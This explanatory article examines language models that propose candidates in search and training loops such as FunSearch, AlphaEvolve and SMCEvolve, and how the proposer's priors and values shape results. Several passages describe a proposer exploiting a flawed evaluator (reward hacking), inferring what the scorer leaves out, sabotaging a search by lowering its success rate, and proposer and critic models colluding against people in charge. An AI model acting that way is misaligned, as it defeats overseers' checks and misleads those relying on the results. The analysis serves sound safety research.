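# Language Models as Optimizers in Training and Search Loops: What Their Priors and Values Add to the Results

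## How a language model runs an optimization loop

An optimization loop generates candidate solutions to a problem, scores them, keeps the better ones and builds the next candidates from those. Evolutionary algorithms have worked this way for decades, generating candidates through random changes. Since about 2023, a growing number of systems have used a large language model (LLM) to write the candidates, while separate software scores them. These systems have found new mathematical constructions, better scheduling rules for data centres and faster ways of training other models.

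People choose the scoring method, but the language model writes every candidate that the scoring software can pick from. Its training gives it habits in how it phrases things, which solutions it favours, and what it treats as acceptable. How many of those habits carry over to the final result is an open question. The answer matters in practice because it determines whether the model that writes the candidates must itself be aligned, meaning that its aims match those of the people using it.

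### The parts of the loop

The proposer is the language model that writes the candidates (papers also call it the optimizer model or the mutation operator). The evaluator scores each candidate, and can be a test suite, a simulator, a benchmark, a proof checker, or sometimes another model. An archive stores the candidates and their scores. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 121 runs, lists one more component, the search procedure, which decides which stored programs are used to produce the next generation.

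A person starts a run by writing a task description and an evaluator, and usually supplies a crude first solution. The software then repeats one cycle. It draws a few candidates from the archive, mostly high-scoring ones, and puts them into a prompt with their scores and the task description. The proposer writes a new candidate, the evaluator runs it and returns a score, and the software saves the candidate and its score in the archive. Pelleriti and colleagues used 100 cycles per run, while some systems have used about a million.

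The model that proposes candidates usually gets no further training during the loop. Its proposals improve because the archive supplies better and better examples for its prompts, and the model continues the pattern.

### A small program search

The following run is invented, but its scores are close to published ones. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a rule must put each into a bin that holds 100 units, without information about later items. The smallest item measures 20 units. The evaluator tests every rule on the same stream of several thousand items, which need at least 2,000 bins. The score is how far the rule's bin count exceeds 2,000, so lower is better.

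| Round | Examples in the prompt | New rule | Bins used | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | First fit: take the first bin with room | 2,128 | 6.4% |
| 1 | First fit | Best fit: take the bin that would have the least space left | 2,116 | 5.8% |
| 2 | First fit, best fit | Best fit, with a bonus for bins that already hold many items | 2,122 | 6.1% |
| 3 | Best fit, the round 2 rule | Best fit if the gap left would be under 5 units; otherwise the roomiest open bin | 2,106 | 5.3% |

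In round 1 the proposer suggests best fit, a standard textbook rule. The rule from round 2 performs worse. It stays in the archive, but the software will draw it less often than best fit. The rule from round 3 performs best because it avoids useless gaps. Suppose an item of 50 units arrives when two bins are open, one with 60 units free and one with 80. Best fit puts the item in the first bin and leaves a gap of 10 units, which is too small for any item. The new rule puts it in the second bin and leaves 30.

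A real search, described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), reached much the same idea. It started from best fit and evolved rules that use the tightest bin only when the fit is very tight. On one standard benchmark, first fit wasted 6.42% of bins, best fit 5.81% and the evolved rule 5.30%. On streams of 100,000 items drawn from a distribution that resembles real scheduling problems, best fit wasted 3.79% and the evolved rule 0.03%.

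### How a proposer differs from older search methods

Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, works on numbers. It computes how the error would change if each number changed slightly, then moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers the error. This requires a score that varies smoothly. A packing rule written in Python doesn't have one, because one line of code can't be changed gradually into another.

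Even where gradient descent applies, it can be a poor way to find a short rule. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) consider parity, where a label depends on whether an even or odd number of *k* secret input bits are switched on. A line of Python can express this rule, but they prove that a standard form of gradient training needs at least on the order of √N/2^b examples, where N is the number of possible secret sets and b is the precision of each gradient in bits. Trying every program in turn needs few examples but an impractical amount of computation, since a 128-symbol alphabet gives 128^10, or about 1.2 × 10^21, strings of ten characters.

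Classical genetic programming, an older method, changes programs by random mutation. It treats a program as a tree and replaces a randomly chosen branch with a randomly generated one. Someone has to decide beforehand which changes the software may make, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues point out that choosing well requires knowledge of the problem.

A language model takes the task description as input, which neither method can do. It has learned from a vast amount of human code, so its guesses resemble what a programmer would try, and few are nonsense. It may also have information about how it is scored. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a prompt that lists the names and values of each earlier program's metrics, including accuracy, above the program. Random mutation can't use these names, but a language model can infer from them what the evaluator measures and,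 in principle, what it leaves out.

### What the loops search over

The simplest case is optimizing a prompt. One model rewrites an instruction, a second model (the executor) uses it to carry out a task, and the executor's accuracy is the score. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, OPRO. In GEPA, a later example, lessons in plain language guide the rewriting.

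In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and the reward function is the code that computes them. A language model can write this code and revise it after each round of training. *Materials science in the era of large language models* describes Eureka, a system that does this for simulated robots.

Programs can be packing rules, scheduling heuristics or chip-level code. They are also useful in mathematics, because a short program can generate an object too large to search for directly. In the work of Romera-Paredes and colleagues, a few lines of code produce a set of more than 200,000 vectors.

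Training methods are the most recent target. In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, which *Large Discovery Models* (2026) uses as a testbed, a coding agent repeatedly edits a single file, train.py. Each version trains a small language model for five minutes and is scored on how well that model predicts held-out text. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes loops of this type that improved public training recipes without human intervention during the search. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) uses a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, and its proposer edits the data as well as the code.

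The proposer's job varies considerably across these cases. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models that serve as one component of a conventional algorithm, which still controls the search, from models that select or design the algorithm. A coding agent that edits a training script and picks the next experiment can influence the search more than a model that fills in the body of one function.

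### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, the system behind the bin-packing result above, in December 2023. The user writes an evaluation function and a program skeleton with one missing piece, such as the function that gives each bin a priority. The prompt contains two earlier versions of that piece, the lower-scoring one first, and then the header of a third version, whose body the model writes. In a typical experiment, 15 samplers ran the language model while 150 evaluators tested its output on ordinary processors, and a run used on the order of a million samples.

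FunSearch splits its archive of programs into separate populations, or islands, so that one early success cannot take over the whole archive. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each from the best program of a surviving island. Within an island, it groups programs that score identically on every test and picks a group with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's score and T is a "temperature" that sets the selection pressure, or how strongly the loop favours high scores. A group that scores one point higher than another is picked about 2.7 times as often when T is 1, and about 22,000 times as often when T is 0.1. Within a group, the loop favours shorter programs. The loop's designers chose that preference, but a reader who finds the resulting programs neat could easily credit the model.

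Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave the language model a modest role, describing it as "a source of diverse (syntactically correct) programs with occasionally interesting ideas". They used Codey, a fast and fairly small model, and found that results depended little on the choice of model as long as it had been trained on enough code. Luck also mattered, since only four of 140 runs on one hard combinatorics problem found the record construction.

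AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, relies more heavily on its proposer than FunSearch did. It evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, while FunSearch evolved one function of ten or twenty lines, and it needs only thousands of samples. The original version used Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many ideas and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. The user marks the blocks of code that the system may change, and the models reply with edits in a search-and-replace format.

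AlphaEvolve's evaluator can return several scores at once. It tests candidates in stages, starting with tests that need little computing, to eliminate bad programs early. A single candidate may use 100 hours of computing. A separate language-model call can grade qualities that are hard to write as code, such as simplicity, so a model's taste can also influence the scores. The program database combines islands with MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate of each of many different types.

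Novikov and colleagues applied the system to more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on a 1969 method in that setting. Results on matrix multiplication got worse when they replaced the pair of models with a single small one, and the system generally improved with better underlying models. FunSearch had not benefited from larger models, so the choice of proposer seems to affect the score more in the newer design.

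### Loops that already act on training

Google has used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of Gemini, the model family that generates AlphaEvolve's proposals. A chip multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices' shapes and the hardware. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that picks the size. Engineers collected real matrix shapes, used half of them to score candidate rules, and held back the rest to test whether the best rule generalized. That rule sped up the operation by 23% on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The work took days instead of the months engineers had needed before.

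A scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovered an average of 0.7% of the computing resources across Google's data centres, capacity that would otherwise have sat idle. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said the feedback loop from one version of AlphaEvolve to the next takes "on the order of months".

The practice has since spread. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a May progress report, describes the system as a core component of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool in chip design. It also reports that the payment company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for Google Cloud customers in December 2025, and the system became generally available in July 2026.

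A tile-size rule changes only how fast the arithmetic runs, so Gemini should learn the same things whichever rule the proposer picks. The proposer's habits have more room to influence the result in the training recipes in *A-Evolve-Training*. One change there altered the mixture of training data, which directly affects what the trained model learns.

### The score and the goal

Every loop maximizes a proxy score, a number that stands in for the true objective, which is what the designers want. For example, if the bin-packing evaluator counted bins but never checked that the items fit, a rule that put everything into one bin would get the best possible score and be worthless. Reward hacking is raising the proxy score in a way that fails or harms the true objective.

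Overfitting can happen without any obvious exploit. Pelleriti and colleagues ran four systems on programming-contest problems, using public tests to guide the search, and then re-scored the results on the contests' private tests. Two of the four had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up. The sample of 30 pairs of runs and problems is too small to rank the systems, but it shows that performance on the private tests can fall sharply while the public score rises.

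Writing a good evaluator takes a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead the system to valid solutions.

### What can leak from the proposer

The proposer's prior is the probability that it would write each candidate before any score has influenced it. *SMCEvolve* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) writes this as p₀(x | q), the probability that the model produces program x given only the task q. For bin packing, best fit has a high p₀, but an excellent, strange rule may have a p₀ so low that it would not appear in a million samples. Scored examples in the prompt then shift the probabilities, ideally far enough for the model to produce such rules.

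Researchers can isolate a proposer's tendencies by removing the score from the loop. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models rewrite small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid rewrite. The programs kept returning to a few structural templates. Classical random mutation showed no comparable convergence under the same procedure.

Values are the proposer's dispositions about what is good or permissible, such as a reluctance to suggest cheating. They overlap with the prior, because this reluctance amounts to a low probability of writing candidates that cheat. A separate term is still useful because values carry over from task to task, while a preference for the best-fit heuristic applies only to bin packing.

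A leak is a trait of the final result that changes when someone swaps the proposer for another model and keeps the evaluator and budget fixed. Making this swap tests for a leak. Any model that grades candidates is part of the evaluator, so it has to stay the same. Runs also differ by chance, as the four successes in 140 show, so one run per model is weak evidence. A stronger model will also often score higher. Differences between results with similar scores are better evidence of a leak, because the scores gave no basis for choosing one result over the other.

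Style, such as variable names, comments and the general look of the code, is the most harmless thing a language model might add to the results. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noted that language models tend to write programs with the traits of human code, a bias that traditional genetic programming lacks. This bias is a benefit when it makes the code easier to read.

The choice of solution matters more, because two packing rules can waste equally few bins on the test stream and behave differently on next year's items, and the model's prior may determine which one the loop finds. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) gives some evidence that this influence is strong. In an automated search over training settings, a second loop wrote new search mechanisms that pushed the model in directions its default search avoided. Validation loss fell by 0.045, compared with 0.009 for the ordinary loop. The spread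 across runs was wide (±0.030), so the fivefold difference is approximate.

A model's judgement about what is acceptable would be its most serious unintended influence on the results. With the faulty evaluator that never checks whether items fit, one proposer might submit the rule that puts every item into a single bin. Another, equally capable, might submit only rules that produce valid packings and add a comment about the missing check. The evaluator gives the first a higher score, so only a proposer's values would keep it from exploiting the flaw.

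There are three views on how much this should worry people who run such loops. The first is that the evaluator determines the outcome, because a candidate survives only on its measured score, wherever it came from. The second is that the result is the proposer's prior reweighted by the score, so the model's tendencies persist wherever the score doesn't distinguish between candidates or the search is too short to remove them. The third is that a capable proposer is an agent that can work out how the evaluator behaves and choose submissions that serve its own aims, so it has to be aligned however good the scoring is.

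## The view that the evaluator decides and the proposer needs no trust

If the evaluator's measurements are sound, a candidate's origin makes no difference. A packing rule that wastes 0.03% of bins does so whether an expert or a random number generator wrote it. Bad candidates use some computing time and are then discarded. On this view, people should put their effort into the evaluator and can take proposals from any model that produces enough good ones.

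Some researchers who run such searches describe their work in these terms. In *Dictionaries, Not Darwin*, a July study of loops that look for scientific equations, Li (2026) writes that "LLMs supply the material; an external set-level search supplies the discovery." In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, the mathematician Gergely Bérczi (2026) reports on three open problems explored with AlphaEvolve and calls the evaluator a "harness". Bérczi says that changing the code that proposes solutions changes only the search strategy, while "changing the harness changes the meaning of the experiment".

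### The propose-and-verify guarantee

Singhal and colleagues formalize the view mathematically, using a simpler procedure than an evolutionary loop. They split labelled examples into a training set and a held-out set. The language model sees only the training set and writes candidate programs without learning how earlier ones scored. Software then runs every program on the held-out set and returns the one with the fewest errors.

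Let p be the probability that a proposed program is good, meaning its error rate on new cases is below a chosen level. The chance that k independent proposals all miss is (1 − p)^k, which falls below 5% when k reaches about 3/p. So the number of proposals needed grows in proportion to 1/p and doesn't depend on how many programs are possible. Singhal and colleagues conclude that "the LLM need not be trusted as a predictor"; it only has to give good programs enough probability for one to turn up.

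Suppose p is 0.02. Since 0.98^149 is about 0.049, 149 proposals give a 95% chance of at least one good program. The evaluator still has to pick it out, and scores on a finite set of cases are noisy. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits this noise: the chance that a program's measured error rate on m random cases is off by more than t is at most 2·exp(−2mt²). A union bound multiplies that chance by the number of programs, because any of the 149 could be the unlucky one. With 10,000 held-out cases, the equation

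149 × 2·exp(−2 × 10,000 × t²) = 0.05

gives t = 0.021. With 95% confidence, then, all 149 measured error rates lie within 2.1 percentage points of the true ones. If the winner fails on 6% of the held-out cases, its true error rate is at most 8.1%.

The winner may still be worse than the best program in the pool by up to 4.2 points, because the winner's score can be 2.1 points too high while the best program's score is 2.1 points too low. The theorem of Singhal and colleagues accounts for this gap. It also requires 95% confidence in both steps together, which raises the number of proposals to 183 and the possible gap to 4.4 points.

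The same calculation for other values of p shows what a worse proposer costs:

| Chance that one proposal is good | Proposals for a 95% chance of at least one | Margin on measured error rates, 10,000 held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 1.9 points |
| 0.02 | 149 | 2.1 points |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 2.4 points |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million | 3.0 points |

Lowering p from 0.02 to one in a million makes the search about 20,000 times longer but adds less than a point to the margin. The proof also doesn't depend on the proposer's motives. A model trying to make the search fail could lower p, but without access to the held-out cases it could make a bad program score well only by luck, which the bound already accounts for.

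Singhal and colleagues used much smaller numbers in their experiments, with 100 training examples, 100 held-out examples and at most five programs. The margin at that size is about 16 points, so a separate test on 10,000 new cases is better evidence. On that test, GPT-5-Thinking, which could run code, scored 100% on several hard tasks, including recognizing 100-digit primes and finding which ten of 100 input bits determined a parity label.

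### What happens when researchers swap the proposer

If the evaluator decides the outcome, replacing the proposer should change little. Li tested this with two very different models. For each problem, the model wrote 100 equations, each independently of the others. Software broke these into terms, such as t²P or e^(−0.192t), and added a set of generic mathematical terms. It then searched for the combination of up to six terms that best fitted the training data. No equation went back to the model for improvement.

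On LLM-SRBench, a benchmark of 239 equation-discovery problems, this method reached a numerical accuracy of 73.2% with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and 77.0% with the much stronger DeepSeek-V4. The best earlier result with the same Llama model was 49.2%, from a method allowed ten times as many model calls. The selection rule made a larger difference than the proposer. Given the same pools of terms, the best rule that judged whole sets solved 169 of 717 runs to a strict standard, while the best rule that ranked terms individually solved 78.

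The two proposers differ more than the four-point gap suggests. The median error with DeepSeek-V4 was about 14 times lower than with Llama, although Li ran DeepSeek-V4 only once per problem and Llama three times. Much of the result also came from the generic terms, which stayed the same when the model changed. On their own they solved 160 of the 717 runs, while the basic version of the method solved 135 with Llama's terms added. Llama's terms did roughly halve the median error outside the training range, but they contributed so little to the number of runs solved that swapping the model couldn't change that number much.

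Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CodeEvolve*, tried several models in an open-source system that resembles AlphaEvolve. One task was to place 32 circles in a unit square without overlap to maximize the sum of their radii. With no change to the prompts, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini each reached 2.93957 in the best of three runs, above AlphaEvolve's reported 2.93794. The smaller gpt-oss-20B first reached 2.93535, then 2.93957 after 50 more rounds.

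Agreement to five decimal places suggests that the models had reached the same limit, where a better proposer could not improve the result. The models differed on other problems. When the task was to fit 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon, Gemini 2.5 models reached a side length of 3.938 and Qwen3-Coder-30B reached 4.028. On an autocorrelation problem, where lower is also better, Qwen3-Coder scored 1.513 and the Gemini models scored 1.554. The two setups had different search budgets, so the choice of model may not explain all of the difference.

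*Large Language Model–Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three proposers on a method for planning routes. The method repeatedly removes and rebuilds part of a route, and the language model rewrote all seven of the method's components. The table gives the average excess over the best known route length on large problems not used in the search.

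| Limit on the test run | Hand-designed method, tuned | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Grok-4.1-Fast | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 iterations | 4.18% | 2.09% | 2.26% | 1.84% |
| 60 seconds | 10.38% | 4.71% | 2.72% | 2.68% |

Every evolved algorithm beat the hand-designed one, which supports the view. Yet Yu and colleagues reject the idea that the models are "interchangeable optimizers". The three evolved algorithms score within half a point of each other when limited to a fixed number of iterations, as candidates were during the search. Under a time limit, which penalizes slow steps, the one from DeepSeek falls two points behind. They ran only one full search per model in this comparison, so some of the gap may be chance.

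These swaps are fairly good evidence that a strong evaluator can bring different proposers to similar scores. They are much weaker evidence about the winning programs' other properties, because almost all the comparisons were of scores.

### The open agency model

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, developed a version of this view as an approach to AI safety. He proposed what he called an open agency, in which generative models draft a range of plans, separate models criticize and compare them, and people guide the choice. Other systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and deadlines. Much of the earlier work on AI safety had imagined a single powerful agent that makes plans, possibly in secret, and carries them out itself.

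For example, several models might each draft a design for a factory while others estimate costs and look for hazards, and the owners would choose among the designs. A dangerous design has no effect unless it is built, and it must first get past the critics and the owners. A design that its proposer explains badly is a good candidate for rejection. As in a search loop, "most outputs are discarded".

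The separation doesn't depend on weak models. Drexler stresses that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so an arbitrarily capable model could fill any of the roles. The proposal is therefore relevant to frontier systems, but it raises the worry that a capable proposer and a capable critic might work together against the people in charge. Drexler later answered that developers can make the systems different on purpose, and that "intentional diversity can almost guarantee failures of AI-to-AI alignment".

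That answer depends on the critics being independent of the proposer, because they serve the same purpose as held-out data in the theorem. A critic that shares the proposer's blind spots will approve the proposer's mistakes, so using one model for both roles removes most of the protection.

Present-day search loops have only some of these safeguards. They separate the evaluator from the proposer, but they often rely on a single evaluator, and nobody reads the thousands of intermediate candidates. Drexler expects an open agency to "make imperfect alignment techniques more effective and failures less catastrophic". This is a weaker claim than that the proposer needs no trust, and it still leaves a reason to align the models that make the proposals.

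### When the proposer never writes a good candidate

The guarantee is empty if p is zero. Singhal and colleagues kept the selection procedure fixed and changed the model, and on many tasks the result fell from perfect to useless. Open models with about 30 billion parameters stayed near 50%, which is chance, on the ten-bit parity and prime-number tasks, as did GPT-5-Thinking when it couldn't run code. No model did better than chance when the labels came from SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. A few lines of Python can compute those labels, and the evaluator would have selected that program if any model had proposed it.

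Li found the same limit in equation discovery. On problems held out until the method was final, 73% of the failures with DeepSeek-V4 came from terms missing from the pool, which no selection rule could have recovered.

A user also learns little from an unsuccessful search about why it failed. After 149 misses, the user can say with 95% confidence only that p, the chance that any one attempt succeeds, is below about 0.02. The model might write the right program on the next attempt or never.

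Because of this gap, the results can depend on the proposer's values as well as its ability. If a model declines to write a certain kind of code, p is near zero for any solution that needs that code. The evaluator can only accept or reject the solutions it receives, so it can't add a missing one, however highly it would have scored it.

### When proposals adapt to the held-out data

The union bound applies only if the model wrote the programs without any information from the held-out cases. Most loops break this condition because they put earlier scores into the next prompt.

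As an extreme example, suppose the held-out set has 10,000 yes-or-no cases, and a proposer submits 1,000 programs that answer at random. Each scores close to 50%. The proposer reads the scores and writes one more program, which takes a majority vote of the first 1,000 after reversing the answers of those that scored below 50%. This program will get about 60% of the held-out cases right, but only about 50% of new ones. For 1,001 programs written independently, the bound would have given a margin of 2.3 points.

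The remedy is to hold back another set of cases and use it only once, after the search has ended. A single program tested on 10,000 untouched cases has a margin of error of 1.4 points, regardless of what happened during the search. Engineers followed this principle when they tested AlphaEvolve's tile-size rule on matrix shapes withheld from the search.

Another option is to stop returning scores to the model, which sometimes doesn't make the results worse. In Li's equation problems, a loop that showed the model its best earlier equations solved 16 of 75 runs, and the same number of independent proposals also solved 16. But on hard bin-packing streams, a search that kept an archive for 20 generations wasted 3.36% of bins, compared with 3.91% for independent proposals, and won all seven comparisons that weren't ties. Assumpção and colleagues also found that their full loop beat repeated use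 of the starting prompt on average. For harder searches, then, users may have to choose between better candidates and the simple guarantee.

Adaptation is much less of a problem when the evaluator can check the result itself instead of sampling its behaviour. For example, it can check whether an arrangement of 32 circles fits in the square and add up their radii. The proposer can study every earlier score without making that sum misleading. The view is strongest for mathematical constructions like this.

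### When the score leaves something out

Even a perfect certificate covers only what the evaluator measures. Bérczi encountered this problem in a task where a program must rebuild a network from all the copies that can be made by deleting one of its points, with the labels scrambled. An early evaluator compared networks by short codes called Weisfeiler–Lehman hashes, which always match for identical networks but sometimes match for different ones too. A program could therefore in principle get a full score for a wrong answer.

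Bérczi replaced the codes with an exact comparison, scrambled each problem in five ways and counted only the worst result. AlphaEvolve then found a method that rebuilt all 896 test networks. This fix was possible because mathematics defines exactly when two networks are the same. Few engineering goals are defined that exactly, and a capable proposer may find a gap the designers missed.

A gap between what the evaluator measures and what is wanted can matter even when nothing exploits it. With p at 0.02, a batch of 149 proposals contains about three good programs on average. Suppose these three are scheduling rules for a data centre that leave the same amount of capacity idle, but one makes small jobs wait for days. An evaluator that measures only idle capacity would not favour the other two. Ten times as many held-out cases would cut the margin from 2.1 points to 0.7 but would not change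 this.

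## The view that the result is the proposer's prior reweighted by the score

In the second view of optimization loops, the result is a compromise between how likely the proposer was to write each candidate and how well each candidate scored. On this view, when two candidates score the same, the result is more likely to be the one the proposer was more likely to write.

Jiang and colleagues put the compromise into a formula. They treat program search as drawing from the distribution

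p*(x) = p₀(x) · e^(βR(x)) / Z

where p₀(x) is the proposer's prior, R(x) is the score, β is the selection pressure and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. When β is zero, the loop returns the model's unfiltered guesses. As β grows, the best-scoring programs take over. In FunSearch's rule for picking programs, 1/T plays the same part as β.

### Where the formula comes from

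Suppose we want a distribution p over programs that scores well on average but stays close to p₀, the model's own distribution. A standard measure of how far p is from p₀ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p(x)/p₀(x)) over programs x drawn from p. We then maximize the average score minus 1/β times this divergence.

At the best p, moving a sliver of probability from one program to another can't raise the total. Every program must therefore offer the same marginal gain, c:

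R(x) − (1/β) · log(p(x)/p₀(x)) = c

Rearranging gives log p(x) = log p₀(x) + βR(x) − βc. Taking exponentials of both sides gives the formula, with e^(−βc) as 1/Z.

Some simple procedures follow the formula without solving this maximization problem. In one, software draws k candidates from a model and picks one with probability proportional to e^(βR). *Q-Probe* (2024) proves that the distribution of the pick approaches the reweighted prior as k grows. For small k the match is only approximate, because a candidate that was not drawn cannot be picked.

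Z cancels when the formula compares two programs, a and b:

p*(a)/p*(b) = p₀(a)/p₀(b) × e^(β(R(a) − R(b)))

The final odds are the prior odds times a factor that depends only on β and the gap in scores.

### When two candidates score the same

When the scores are equal, the exponent is zero, so the factor is 1 at every β. In the data-centre example, suppose the proposer has a 0.015 probability of writing the rule that makes small jobs wait and a 0.001 probability of writing a fair rule that scores equally high. The odds favour the first rule 15 to 1 before selection, and they stay the same however hard the loop selects.

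Selection changes how common each score is, but among programs with the same score, each trait stays as common as it was among those programs in the prior. A trait the evaluator doesn't measure can still become more common overall if it goes along with high scores. For instance, careful programmers may write both clearer code and better rules.

This also holds under greedy selection. If a loop makes independent draws and keeps the first program to reach the top score, that program is a random draw from the proposer's top-scoring programs. To make the fair rule more likely, the designers have to measure waiting times or change what the proposer tends to write.

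### When the better candidate is unfamiliar

Suppose a familiar candidate has prior probability 0.9 and scores 0.80, while an unfamiliar one has prior probability 0.001 and scores 0.90. The prior odds are 900 to 1 for the familiar candidate. The two become equally likely when e^(0.1β) = 900, which gives β = ln(900)/0.1, or about 68.

| β | Factor from the score gap | Odds after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
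| 0 | 1 | 900 to 1 for the familiar candidate |
| 20 | 7.4 | 122 to 1 for the familiar candidate |
| 50 | 148 | 6 to 1 for the familiar candidate |
| 68 | about 900 | about even |
| 100 | about 22,000 | 24 to 1 for the unfamiliar candidate |

Jiang and colleagues used a β of 20. How strongly this favors higher scores depends on the units of the score. In their tests on making code faster, the score is the speedup, so the reweighting favors a program that runs three times as fast as the reference over one that runs twice as fast by a factor of about 485 million. On a circle-packing problem, it favors a score of 0.9993 over one of 0.9514 by a factor of only 2.6, although the first is close to AlphaEvolve's result and the second is mediocre.

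A high β doesn't help if the proposer never writes the unfamiliar candidate. If the candidate's prior probability is 0.001, the proposer needs about 693 independent draws to have an even chance of writing it at least once.

The two calculations are related. If β is 68 and all other programs score much lower, the unfamiliar candidate has a probability of about one half, which is 500 times its prior. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) analyses rejection sampling, which draws from the original model and keeps each draw with a probability that depends on its score. The number of draws needed grows in proportion to the largest ratio of a candidate's new probability to its prior, which here is 500.

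### How SMCEvolve approaches the target in stages

SMCEvolve, the system that Jiang and colleagues built on the formula, tries to avoid most of that work. It uses sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical technique that reaches a difficult distribution through a series of easier ones. These have the form p₀(x) · e^(β_t R(x)), where β_t rises from zero to its full value, so each distribution favours high scores slightly more than the one before.

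A run starts with eight programs on each of two islands, all drawn from the prior. At each stage the software raises β_t and gives every program the weight e^((β_t − β_(t−1))R). It then draws parents in proportion to these weights, so it tends to copy high-scoring programs and drop low-scoring ones. The prior p₀ cancels out of the weights because neighbouring bridges both contain it, so it enters through the starting programs and what the model writes next.

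The model then rewrites each parent twice in a row. The software always accepts a rewrite that scores higher, and it accepts one that scores lower with a probability that shrinks as the drop in score grows. At the full β of 20, a rewrite that drops from 0.90 to 0.80 has a 14% chance of being accepted. Accepting some worse rewrites lets the search leave a dead end.

The size of each step depends on the spread of the scores. The software looks for the largest rise in β_t that keeps the effective number of programs at 90% of the total, or 7.2 out of 8. If a single program had all the weight, the effective number would be 1. The run ends when β_t reaches its target.

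Jiang and colleagues compared SMCEvolve with simpler ways of picking parents on a problem with 21 circles. The best of three runs scored 0.9993 with SMCEvolve, 0.9760 when always copying the best program, and 0.9514 when ignoring the score. SMCEvolve also beat three other systems on nine of ten mathematical problems with fewer model calls. Three runs per setting is weak evidence, but it suggests that raising the selection pressure gradually helps. All the systems used the same mix of language models, so the comparison can't show which of the proposer's traits carry over into the results.

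### What the bound on model calls assumes

The theory behind SMCEvolve limits how many model calls it needs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number grows as

βΔ / (ε²(1 − ρ))

Here Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, and ε is the error allowed when the final programs are used to estimate an average over the target distribution. ρ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the results of repeated rewriting depend on the starting program for longer. Doubling β therefore about doubles the number of calls, while the number needed with independent draws can grow as fast as e^(βΔ).

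The proof assumes that scores have a finite range and that each bridging distribution is close to the next. Jiang and colleagues designed the step-size rule to keep these distributions close, but they don't prove that it does. The proof also assumes that programs which follow a bridging distribution still follow it after rewriting, and that repeated rewriting approaches that distribution at a steady rate from any starting program.

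That steady rate hides much of the difficulty. If each rewrite were a fresh draw from the prior, independent of the parent, a standard result on such chains would give 1 − ρ = 1/500 in the example with a β of 68, which multiplies the bound by 500. The staged search takes little compute only if good parents make the unfamiliar program much easier to write, which the theorem assumes but does not prove.

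SMCEvolve also departs from the theory when it accepts rewrites. The exact rule depends on how likely the model was to write each program and to make each edit in reverse. These probabilities aren't available from commercial models, so the software treats their combined ratio as 1. Jiang and colleagues argue that small edits keep the ratio close to 1, and cite high acceptance rates as indirect support. But their rule accepts or rejects on scores alone, so high acceptance rates are weak evidence about the ratio. Small errors can also accumulate, so that a ratio of 1.05 per edit compounds to about 130 over 100 edits.

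Leaving out the ratio changes which distribution the score reweights. If the model's edits are reversible in the statistical sense, the loop reweights the distribution that the model would settle into if it kept rewriting programs indefinitely with no score. A neutral chain measures this distribution, which need not equal p₀, the distribution of programs the model writes from the task description alone.

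### Why a chain of learners converges to its prior

A theorem from the study of language gives conditions under which the two distributions do match. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses a chain of learners, each of whom learns a language from sentences produced by the previous learner. Each learner starts with a prior over possible languages and updates it on those sentences using Bayes' rule. The learner then samples a language from the updated distribution and uses it to produce sentences for the next learner.

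They proved that the probability of each language converges to its prior probability, whatever language the chain began with and however many sentences each learner hears. The core of the proof is short. Suppose one learner's language follows the prior, P(h). The sentences d that this learner produces then have their average probability under the prior, P(d). The next learner picks language h with probability

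Σ P(h | d) · P(d) = P(h)

where the sum runs over all possible sentences. Once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. It also moves towards the prior from elsewhere, because the starting language enters the chain only once, while the prior affects every learner's inference.

For example, suppose language A has prior probability 0.7 and language B has 0.3, and each learner hears one sentence that points to the right language 90% of the time. If the chain starts with B, the chance that the learner speaks A is 28% after one generation, 45% after two, 65% after five and 70% after ten.

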